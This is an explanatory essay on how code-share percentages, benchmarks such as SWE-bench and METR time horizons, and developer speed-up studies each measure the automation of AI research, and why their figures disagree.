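# AI code share, task benchmarks and developer speed-up: what each says about the pace of automating AI research

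## The three kinds of figure and why they disagree

Several companies that use AI to develop AI publish figures on how much of the work it does, and the figures are hard to reconcile. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026. Google put the AI share of its new code at 75% in April, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). But in October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, had examined its own work and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce better AI models, and "end-to-end" means across the whole process, from choosing the goal to a checked result.

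All of these statements can be true together, because they concern different parts of the work. The first two are code shares, meaning the percentage of some body of code that a firm attributes to AI. Firms differ in which code they count and how they decide what to attribute to AI. A task benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure how often an AI system completes the tasks without help. A speed-up is the time people need for a stated set of tasks without AI, divided by the time they need with it, so 1.25x means 20% less time. Following a single piece of work from start to finish shows why the three kinds of figure disagree.

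### How a software change gets made

Suppose an accounting program crashes whenever a customer exports a very long report. Somebody first has to decide to fix it this week, ahead of other complaints. An engineer then designs a fix, such as splitting the report into several files or writing it out piece by piece. After that, the engineer writes the code, perhaps thirty lines, runs the tests, finds that the fix has broken the export of short reports, and revises the code. When the tests pass, the engineer submits a pull request, a packaged change to the codebase that colleagues review before it is merged. A colleague asks why the program now uses twice the memory. After an answer or a revision, the change is added to the shared codebase. Code that reaches this stage is called merged code, which excludes the drafts, one-off scripts and experiments produced along the way.

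Writing code is a fairly small part of a developer's work. For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in the summer of 2024 about how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities in the previous week. Coding took about 11% of the week, meetings and other communication 12%, debugging 9%, design 6% and code review 5%. Only about one in twelve of the invited developers answered, and all of them worked at one company, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. A 2026 field study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, found a much higher share for writing code, 29%, but had just 21 participants. The figures differ partly because "coding" is defined differently. One survey cited in *Knowledge Activation* (2026) puts the share above 60% when coding includes debugging and refactoring (tidying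 code without changing what it does). In the narrow sense, writing code takes up a minority of the week in every one of these counts.

AI first entered this chain at the writing step, by suggesting snippets that engineers copied into their files. It has since spread to the steps before and after. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs code and works through many steps on one instruction, so an engineer can give it the bug report and get back a design, the code and test results. At Anthropic, engineers now mostly direct and review, and an automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they merge. People still work at both ends of the chain. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* describes Google's 75% as code that AI generates and human developers then review. Anthropic reports that human review has become a new bottleneck there because engineers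 now push so much more code.

### What a research project adds

An AI research project includes the whole software chain and also involves other work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results.

Suppose a team suspects that a model would learn arithmetic better if its training examples came in a different order. The team has a dozen other ideas and too little computing power to test them all, so it has to choose. Writing the code for the experiment is then much like fixing the export crash. Next the team has to wait, which has no real counterpart in the software case. The experiment needs specialised chips that other teams also want, and the training run itself takes time. Somebody also has to watch the run, since large runs fail in ways that call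 for rules of thumb and improvised repairs. At the end the team has a result, say a two-point gain on an arithmetic test, and has to work out whether it came from the new ordering or from chance, whether it would hold for a model a hundred times larger, and what to try next.

AI has advanced unevenly along this chain. According to Anthropic, Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in its ability to choose which goals to pursue. Chan and colleagues point to an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases better than human experts could. But choosing between two existing ideas is much easier than coming up with a good one. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that its researchers were contributing code faster and running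 more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not keep pace with those increases because research has many potential bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results.

### Where each figure belongs on the chain

A code share measures only the writing step. Firms usually calculate it late, when code merges or at least when it counts as new code, but they count lines, which come from writing. The percentage doesn't reflect how long the design took, how many hours a reviewer spent, or whether the change was worth making. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, makes the same objection to the largest industry claims, which it says describe how much human typing AI has replaced, or the volume of output, but don't show how much value a developer delivers per hour. A code share can therefore rise from 50% to 75% while people spend almost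 as many hours on each change as before.

A task benchmark covers more of the chain, but it leaves out choosing the problem at the start and reviewing the work at the end. In SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, the model gets a real open-source codebase and a report of a bug that someone else decided was worth fixing. It succeeds if its change fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests, which stand in for a reviewer. Scores also depend heavily on which tasks are included. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, and fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

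Some evaluators express results of this kind as a time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need, not the agent's running time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, maintains the best-known series. On its measure, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, up from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 two years earlier. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can replace a person for 12 hours of ordinary work, since Chan and colleagues note that real R&D has ambiguous objectives, coordination across projects and messier feedback than benchmarks capture.

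A speed-up is measured in human time. It can in principle cover every step from design to merging, so it is the closest of the three to what a forecaster wants. But it holds only for the stated set of tasks, and it leaves out hours when nobody is working because everyone is waiting for chips. Uplift is a looser term for any gain in human output caused by access to AI, however it is measured. One estimate of uplift comes from March 2026, when the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff guessed that they produced around four times as much output with AI as without it. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

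Researchers have two main ways to measure such gains more reliably. In a randomised trial, chance decides which people or tasks get AI, so that the groups differ only in that. Telemetry is data that tools and repositories record automatically, such as commits (saved sets of changes), sessions with an agent and accepted suggestions. It is easy to collect in large amounts, but activity counts change for many reasons. As a warning, *EngThrive* (2026) cites a rise of more than 20% in pull requests per developer at Microsoft in the first two months of mandatory remote work in 2020, which had nothing to do with AI.

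Trials are prone to selection effects, which bias results when the cases researchers observe differ systematically from those they miss. When METR tried to repeat an earlier trial with 2026 tools, developers increasingly declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, according to *The Substrate Collapse* (2026). Their refusals biased the measured speed-up downward, and METR could not get a reliable estimate. Even sound studies often measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, finds that studies use many measures of productivity but each uses only a few, so their results cannot be combined into a common estimate.

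None of the three kinds of figure covers the chain end-to-end, and the term is used in more than one sense. Anthropic describes a project of April 2026 as open-ended research that Claude ran "end to end". Its agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do, compared with about 23% for two human researchers in a week. That is an impressive result, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the project was not end-to-end in the stricter sense, which includes choosing the problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, tested whether recent models could discover a training technique as good as one in a human paper they had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human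 technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The two results are compatible if AI is much better at pursuing a goal with a clear score than at finding a new method, though comparison with a single technique is thin evidence that AI is worse at finding new methods.

### Why forecasters care

Unlike most tools, AI that speeds up AI research improves AI itself. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems generate software improvements, which lead to more capable systems that generate further improvements.

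Suppose AI makes the whole research process 1.25x as fast, so that a laboratory makes a year's worth of progress in 9.6 months. If the speed-up stays at 1.25x, three years' worth takes 28.8 months, a useful but unremarkable gain. But if the first year's worth produces a model that raises the speed-up to 1.5x, and that model's successor raises it to 2x, the second and third years' worth take 8 and 6 months, and all three take 23.6 months. If the pattern continued, each year's worth would take less time than the last until something else limited the pace. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study on METR's site, mentions economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. But computing power may run short, and so may the time of the people who review results and choose directions. Forecasters disagree about, among other things,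 how soon either shortage would limit progress.

Laboratories are deliberately pursuing the loop. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The evidence is divided on whether the loop has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. As Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x, so a year's progress at the old pace might now take anywhere from four to eleven months. Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in October, but by late November its chief was calling AI self-improvement a major factor in the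 laboratory's recent gains, according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*.

A forecaster who treated Anthropic's 80% as the fraction of research that AI had automated in a model of this loop would predict a very different future from one who started with Google DeepMind's finding. Before using either, the forecaster has to establish what a given code share counts and what a benchmark success rate shows. The next step is to read the randomised trials and correct them for missing developers and missing tasks. Telemetry and staff surveys fill some of the remaining gaps. Finally, checking the measures against the pace of AI progress helps determine how much weight each should have in a forecast.

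## Establish what a code share counts

A code share is a fraction, and a firm has a lot of freedom over both halves of it. The bottom half can be the lines merged this month, everything anybody ran this month, or the entire codebase. The top half depends on how much AI has to contribute before a line counts as AI's. The percentage often circulates without either choice attached, so a forecaster has to piece them together from footnotes, product documentation and the exact wording of speeches. These are the questions to put to it:

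- Does it count lines, commits or pull requests?
- Does it cover merged code only, or scripts and experiments too?
- Is it a share of new code or of the whole codebase?
- Must AI have written the code, or is assistance enough?
- Does the attribution rest on logs, on declared metadata or on somebody's estimate?
- Which teams does it include?
- Who published it, and what do they gain from a high number?

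### One repository, four shares

Suppose a team keeps its code in one repository, which holds 100,000 lines at the end of a week. The team has used a coding agent for some months, and 12,000 of those lines came from it. During the week the team merged twenty pull requests, which added 5,000 lines. Of these, the agent wrote 3,000 that can be matched to its logs. It also drafted 500 that engineers rewrote so heavily that the lines no longer match its logs. Build tools that don't use AI generated another 500, and people typed the other 1,000. Eighteen of the twenty pull requests contain at least one line from the agent. The team also ran 7,000 lines of one-off scripts and experiments that it never merged, and the agent wrote 6,600 of them.

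| What the share counts | Attributed to AI | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the whole codebase | 12,000 | 100,000 | 12% |
| Lines merged this week | 3,000 | 5,000 | 60% |
| All lines written this week, including scripts and experiments | 9,600 | 12,000 | 80% |
| Merged pull requests with at least one AI line | 18 | 20 | 90% |

A spokesperson could honestly give any of these figures as "the share of our code that AI writes". People typed 1,400 lines that week whichever figure is used.

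Smaller choices also change the result. If the team counts the 500 rewritten lines as AI-assisted, the merged share rises from 60% to 70%. Excluding the build tools' output from the total instead gives 67%, and doing both gives 78%. The share that includes scripts is also easy to inflate by accident. If the agent had written another 7,000 lines of throwaway plotting code, that share would have risen from 80% to 87%, while the merged share would have stayed at 60%.

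### How a tool decides that a line is AI's

The most careful attribution uses logs. Anthropic documents one such method for Claude Code, its coding agent, which gives customers a dashboard of their own code shares. When a pull request merges, the software finds every Claude Code session that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after. It then compares the lines the pull request added with what Claude wrote, ignoring differences in spacing, capitalization and quotation mark style. It excludes blank lines, lines containing only brackets, and machine-generated files such as build outputs and lock files (lists of the exact versions of outside software that a program needs). Code that developers have changed by more than 20% isn't attributed to Claude.

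Anthropic describes the result as a deliberate underestimate, and for the most part that seems right. The method misses Claude's work when a session is too old, and it doesn't count a heavily edited draft, even one that supplied the whole design. But at least one likely error overstates Claude's share. The software checks added lines, and moving code between files normally shows up as a deletion in the old file and an addition in the new one. If Claude moves a 300-line function that a person wrote, the 300 lines may well count as Claude's. The dashboard also reports the percentage of pull requests that contain Claude's code, and a single line is enough for a pull request to count. In the invented repository, the code share could be 67% while the pull request figure is 90%.

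Other vendors use different counting rules. Qoder, another AI coding tool, reports an "AI share of committed code" that excludes abnormally large commits, assuming that most are bulk imports or migrations that nobody wrote by hand. This makes sense for a person's work, but firms now also give large migrations to agents, so the filter could discard some of the agents' biggest contributions.

The older version of Copilot, the coding assistant from the code-hosting platform GitHub, suggested snippets that developers accepted or rejected, so accepted lines were a natural measure of AI-written code. An agent edits files directly, often without anyone explicitly accepting each change, so GitHub counts agent edits separately from suggestions. A firm that still calculated its AI code share from accepted suggestions would see that share fall as its engineers moved to agents.

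Metadata declaring AI use is a cruder measure. Some tools add a note to a commit naming the AI as co-author, and some firms ask engineers to tick a box. The note usually covers the whole commit, however little of it AI wrote, and it is missing if the engineer deletes it or pastes the code in from a chat window. The remaining method is to ask someone for an estimate, which appears to be the source of several of the best-known figures.

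### Anthropic's two figures

Anthropic can attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines it merges to production. Its leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but Anthropic notes that their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. The two figures count different code (the second and third rows of the table above), so they don't contradict each other.

Anthropic gives two reasons for calling the lower figure conservative. Its attribution pipeline misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include auto-generated code and other material that no person wrote by hand. Suppose that out of every 100 merged lines, the pipeline credits Claude with 82, and that of the other 18, build tools produced 8, Claude wrote 3 that the pipeline missed, and people wrote 7. Then Claude wrote 85 of the 92 lines written by either Claude or a person, which is 92%. Anthropic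 hasn't published the actual size of either correction, but both raise the share.

Auto-generated lines also cap a share calculated this way. If build tools produce 8% of merged lines, the share cannot pass 92%, even in a company where nobody types any code. A forecaster who saw the figure level off there might mistake this cap for a limit on what AI can do.

A third Anthropic figure comes from a product announcement, *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, which reported that "across teams, 70–90% of code" was being written with Claude Code's assistance. The range is compatible with a company-wide figure above 80%, but the definition is looser, because "with assistance" may include code that a person mostly wrote. The customer dashboard that the announcement promotes also excludes auto-generated files, whereas the 80% figure includes them. Anthropic was selling the dashboard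 and used the high share among its own engineers to promote it.

Anthropic puts Claude's share of merged code in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The share rose to 80% over the next fifteen months, and none of the definitional choices above could explain an increase that large.

### The prediction of 90%

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had forecast this rise. In an interview in March 2025, he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He was less certain that it would be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, saying only that it "may" be. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. He did not specify whose code he meant or which code counted.

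Six months later, in September, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He suggested that people thought his prediction had failed because the company hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. In a conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, he went further and said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". News articles reported the "absolutely true" claim rather than the qualified one.

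In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed the prediction in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He read it charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone, because it would look much worse as a claim about all professional programmers. He defined the relevant code as the kind that Anthropic's employees write or might otherwise have written, probably measured by what they commit to the relevant repositories. This definition excludes the code that models produce in bulk during their own training, and probably one-off scripts as well. It includes code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, such as a web page for browsing experiment results, if people sometimes write that sort of code.

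On this definition, Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines. A minority of teams had reached 90%, so Amodei could describe "many teams" accurately and still give a false impression of the company. Greenblatt thought AI's share of all useful code, including scripts that ran once, was hard to measure but probably closer to 90% than to 50%. He concluded that the prediction had failed, and guessed that it would come true between nine and fifteen months after Amodei made it.

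Greenblatt's 50% is also an estimate. He disclosed that he had drawn on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees, which outsiders can't check, and that he had expected the prediction to fail. He also said that Amodei gained from implying that his forecast had come true and that AI was advancing quickly. Redwood Research suggested that Anthropic publish the number in a formal document, such as the system card it releases with each model, and specify exactly how it had measured it.

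Anthropic's May 2026 figure has a footnote on scripts and attribution gaps that clarifies much of what the figure counts. The figure also allows a rough check of Greenblatt's timetable. In May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction and near the end of Greenblatt's window, the AI share of merged code was above 80%, or perhaps around 90% after the two corrections that Anthropic describes. So Amodei was right about the direction, but on the stricter definition the change took two or three times as long as he predicted. An error of that size matters to forecasters who use his later predictions, and they would miss it if they took "absolutely true" at face value.

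### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google has the longest public series of code-share figures of any large firm. In October 2024, Google (2024) announced that AI generated more than a quarter of all its new code, which engineers then "reviewed and accepted". Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors the same on Alphabet's *2024 Q3 Earnings Call* (2024). The figure was 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026.

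The series covers new code, but some early coverage missed this. ITPro's *Google CEO says more than 25% of the company's code* reported that AI had generated over a quarter of Google's "internal source code", which would mean the whole codebase. If a company adds 10% to its codebase in a year and AI writes a quarter of the addition, AI has written only about 2% of the whole codebase.

Google's description of what engineers do has also changed between announcements. In 2024, it said that AI generated the code and engineers reviewed and accepted it. In June 2025, Pichai said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*) that around 30% of code "uses AI-generated suggestions or whatever it is", which sounds more like assistance than authorship. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the April 2026 version, in which AI generated the code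 and engineers approved it. Approval may mean the same as acceptance did in 2024, but the work under review had changed. Semafor reported that Pichai called the April workflow "truly agentic", with engineers supervising teams of agents where they had once prompted for completions.

This makes it hard to treat 25%, 50% and 75% as measurements of the same thing. If Google counted accepted suggestions in 2024 and later added the lines that agents write directly, which GitHub tracks separately for Copilot, part of the rise would come from the new category. Google's announcements don't settle this, since they don't explain how the company attributes code to AI or treats scripts and auto-generated files. The share has surely risen, as no plausible change of method would triple it alone, but the size of the rise, 50 points in eighteen months, is less certain.

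Meta's figure looks similar to Google's but measures the share of engineers who pass a threshold of AI use. Semafor reported that Meta was aiming for similar levels by the middle of 2026, but Meta's internal target was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If all engineers commit equal amounts, Meta could meet that target with AI's share of its code anywhere from about 49% to more than 90%. The share is about 49% if the 65% barely pass the threshold and the others use no AI. It can exceed 90% if the 65% use AI for all their code and the others use it for most of theirs.

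Microsoft's often-quoted figure of 20% to 30% comes from its chief executive, Satya Nadella, who gave it in a conversation with Mark Zuckerberg at a Meta event in April 2025. The figure is unclear on almost every question in the list. Nadella qualified it with "maybe". He spoke of code inside Microsoft's repositories, which taken literally includes decades of old code, though he probably meant recent code. He limited the claim to some projects without naming them. He also described the code as "written by software", which would also cover code generated by the build tools in the invented repository. A forecaster can conclude that AI was writing a noticeable amount of code on some Microsoft teams in early 2025, but the figure is too vague to compare with Google's 30% from the same spring.

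Google, Microsoft and Anthropic sell coding assistants, and investors reward signs that AI is cutting costs. Executives at these companies can therefore be expected to choose, from several defensible definitions of code share, the one that gives the highest figure. These incentives are no reason to think the figures are false, and listed companies face legal penalties for misleading investors on an earnings call.

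### What surveys of developers count

Surveys cover developers outside the AI companies, but they rely on respondents' memory rather than logs. Sonar, which sells software that checks code for defects, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals who wrote code or managed developers. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025.

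The phrase "generated or significantly assisted" is broader than Anthropic's, since an engineer who typed every line after a long exchange with a chatbot could reasonably count all of it. Sonar's figure is also an average over people rather than lines. Suppose one developer writes 100 lines, 90% of them with AI, and another writes 900 lines, 20% with AI. Their average share is 55%, but AI had a hand in only 27% of their combined lines. If heavy users of AI commit more code than others, 42% understates the share of lines, and if they commit less, it overstates it. Managers' answers add more guesswork, and Sonar sells code checking, so it has an incentive to publicise how much AI code needs checking.

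In the 2025 edition of the yearly survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, 85% of developers said they regularly used AI for coding and development. This is a share of developers, not of code, so it includes a developer who asks a chatbot one question every morning and types everything by hand. Together with Sonar's 42%, it suggests that in 2025 most developers used AI, but AI had a significant part in less than half of the code.

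EconoTimes concludes that no one has measured the share for the whole industry, and this seems correct. The firms with good logs are unusual, while the surveys that cover ordinary firms don't have logs. The gap matters less for a forecast about AI research, because that forecast concerns the laboratories rather than the whole industry. It matters a good deal for anyone using an industry survey to check a laboratory's number.

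### A percentage near its ceiling

In October 2026 the host of the *Big Technology Podcast* asked Pichai to update the old figure of 25% for the share of Google's code written by AI, a statistic that Pichai had done more than most to popularise. Dominguez (2026), in *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours*, quotes his answer: "That number in our world today is like meaningless". Pichai explained that AI now deeply influences every part of the code that Google touches. The company follows other measures instead, which Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA*, describes broadly as productivity and quality. Pichai said that rollbacks, the changes that engineers have to undo after releasing them, had fallen by a third in the four weeks since the launch of Gemini 4 Argon, a model that he was promoting.

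His objection is strongest against a count of assisted code. Once every engineer works with an agent open all day, that count stays at 100%, whatever the agents later learn to do. The share of merged lines traceable to AI can still rise. When it goes from 80% to 90%, the share from every other source falls from a fifth to a tenth, a real change in who writes the code. But at that level, auto-generated files and gaps in the logs can easily add up to several percentage points, as much as the figure moves in a year. A laboratory that wants its share to stay informative would have to publish the size of both alongside it. It would also have to publish the percentage for each team, since Anthropic's average of about 50% in October 2025 included some teams that had already reached 90%.

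## Establish what a benchmark success rate shows

A benchmark score is easier to define than a code share. The tasks and the scoring rule are the same for everyone, so two laboratories that report 70% on one benchmark mean much the same thing. How well a 70% score reflects performance outside the benchmark is harder to judge, and depends on where the tasks came from and how they are scored.

### How SWE-bench works and why it saturated

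SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as a problem reported on GitHub and fixed with a pull request. As OpenAI explains, that pull request supplies both the reference solution and the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in place. The others pass both before and after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else.

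According to Epoch AI, the model receives what a maintainer (someone who looks after an open-source project and decides which changes go in) would have seen before the fix. It writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Software then applies the patch and runs both sets of tests, which stay hidden from the model. If the export crash described earlier were a SWE-bench task, one test might export a very long report and another a short one. A patch that passed both would count as a success even if it doubled the program's memory use, the problem a colleague noticed in review.

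Most laboratories reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by hand. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of these were still flawed, so even a perfect model might score only 90% to 95%. Anthropic reports that models went from scoring in the low single digits to saturating SWE-bench in two years. Much of that was real improvement, but the tasks came from public repositories, and a model trained on a fix can reproduce it without solving the problem, which is called contamination. OpenAI investigated SWE-bench Verified, found contamination and basic design faults, and concluded that scores on it no longer gave a meaningful signal about software skills.

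OpenAI then recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' success rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of that benchmark too. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

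Broken tasks can push a score either way. Some tests check for details that the task description never mentions, so they reject correct patches. Others check too little and pass incomplete patches. A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken tasks. If 249 are broken, at least 105 did. Some of those passes may still have been correct patches. The share of sound tasks that the model solves could therefore be higher or lower than 80.3%.

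### Time horizons, step by step

A percentage on a fixed set of tasks can't compare models that are far apart in ability, because the weaker one scores near zero or the stronger one near the maximum. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR proposed the time horizon to avoid this problem by putting all models on one scale, measured in hours of human work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR assigns each task a length. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times and leaves out failed attempts. For example, if four engineers try a task and three finish, in two, four and eight hours, METR multiplies the three times together and takes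 the cube root, so the task counts as a four-hour task. Tasks typically have about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian (2026). For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on a time supplied by an expert instead.

METR then runs the AI six times on each task, with a limit on time and on tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A program scores each run as a success or a failure. Here are results for an invented agent that tried 40 tasks, ten at each of four lengths:

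| Time a skilled person needs | Runs | Successes | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 60 | 56 | 93% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 60 | 41 | 68% | 75% |
| 4 hours | 60 | 32 | 53% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 60 | 15 | 25% | 25% |

The last column comes from a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones. If p is the probability of success and t the task length, the curve has the formula

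ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α reflects how capable the agent is, and β reflects how much its odds fall each time the task length doubles. With t in hours, the best fit to the table has α = 1.10 and β = 0.55. In this example, the odds are 9 to 1 for 15-minute tasks and fall by a factor of three whenever the length quadruples, to 3 to 1 at one hour, 1 to 1 at four hours and 1 to 3 at 16 hours. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a 50% chance, so the agent's 50% time horizon is four hours. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches at about 42 minutes. METR's real fit differs slightly because it gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

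An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every four-hour task. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A team gets much more out of the agent if it knows which tasks the agent always completes, because it can hand those over with little checking instead of having to check everything.

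### The latest values, and the limit of the tasks

Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in early 2026, up from about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year earlier, according to Anthropic's summary of METR's results. That eightfold rise is three doublings in twelve months, or one about every four months, compared with about every seven months on the earlier trend.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the enlarged task suite as "nearly saturated". In January, METR's Ajeya Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast looked much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra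 points out that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR more often had to guess how long those take people.

The interval widens so much near the top of the suite because a modest change in success rate there greatly changes the estimated horizon. Suppose a stronger agent's curve has the same slope as the invented agent's and passes through 75% at 16 hours, the longest length in the table. Its horizon is then 64 hours. If the curve passes through 90% instead, the horizon is 256 hours. The two cases differ by nine successes in 60 runs at 16 hours, and no task in the set is long enough to check either horizon.

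On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A month later, METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR judged the advance to be roughly on trend and thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based these conclusions partly on the trend and on information from Anthropic, because the task results alone were no longer enough.

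METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

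The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more dependable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, which would turn 12 hours into about seven.

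A steady doubling time doesn't imply steady progress in skill. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A small improvement could therefore take a model from three minutes to 30, but the next tenfold gain, from 30 minutes to five hours, would require a much larger one. Part of the rapid rise in 2024 came from models crossing this range, and the models of 2026 are far beyond it.

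### Why a score can overstate usefulness

METR designs its tasks to be fair to both people and AI, so each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. The people METR times have never seen the project before, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An engineer who has worked on the codebase for years might do it in half an hour, so an agent that completes it would replace 30 minutes of that engineer's work.

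Ordinary work is also messier. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when their work was scored on overall quality rather than only on whether it passed an automatic check. METR later wrote that people had taken its original result to cover all tasks, when it covered only software tasks that a program could score, and that it wished it had made this clearer.

The gap persists in recent models. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The test is demanding and a small research group's work is a narrow sample, but these were the strongest public models.

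Naam (2026) makes a larger claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark horizon, which METR did not measure, from the Epoch index, and METR's alternative curves can double the horizon at 80% reliability. Real requests probably also include some that nobody could complete as written. These problems could account for much of a 33-fold gap, but hardly all of it.

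### Why a score can understate usefulness

Agents in these tests work alone. If an agent misreads an instruction early and spends the rest of the run on the wrong problem, the run counts as a failure, even though an engineer checking its work could have corrected it with one sentence. METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpret subtle instructions on difficult tasks, which is the kind of error a supervisor can easily fix. An agent with a 50% success rate can therefore be very useful to someone who catches its mistakes early.

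Testers also limit how many tokens an agent can use. METR checks whether each model had a large enough token budget, but a laboratory with a valuable problem can use far more. In Anthropic's weak-supervision project, the agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. Results also depend on the software around the model. METR chooses and adjusts this software using a small set of practice tasks, while a company can tune its own tools for months.

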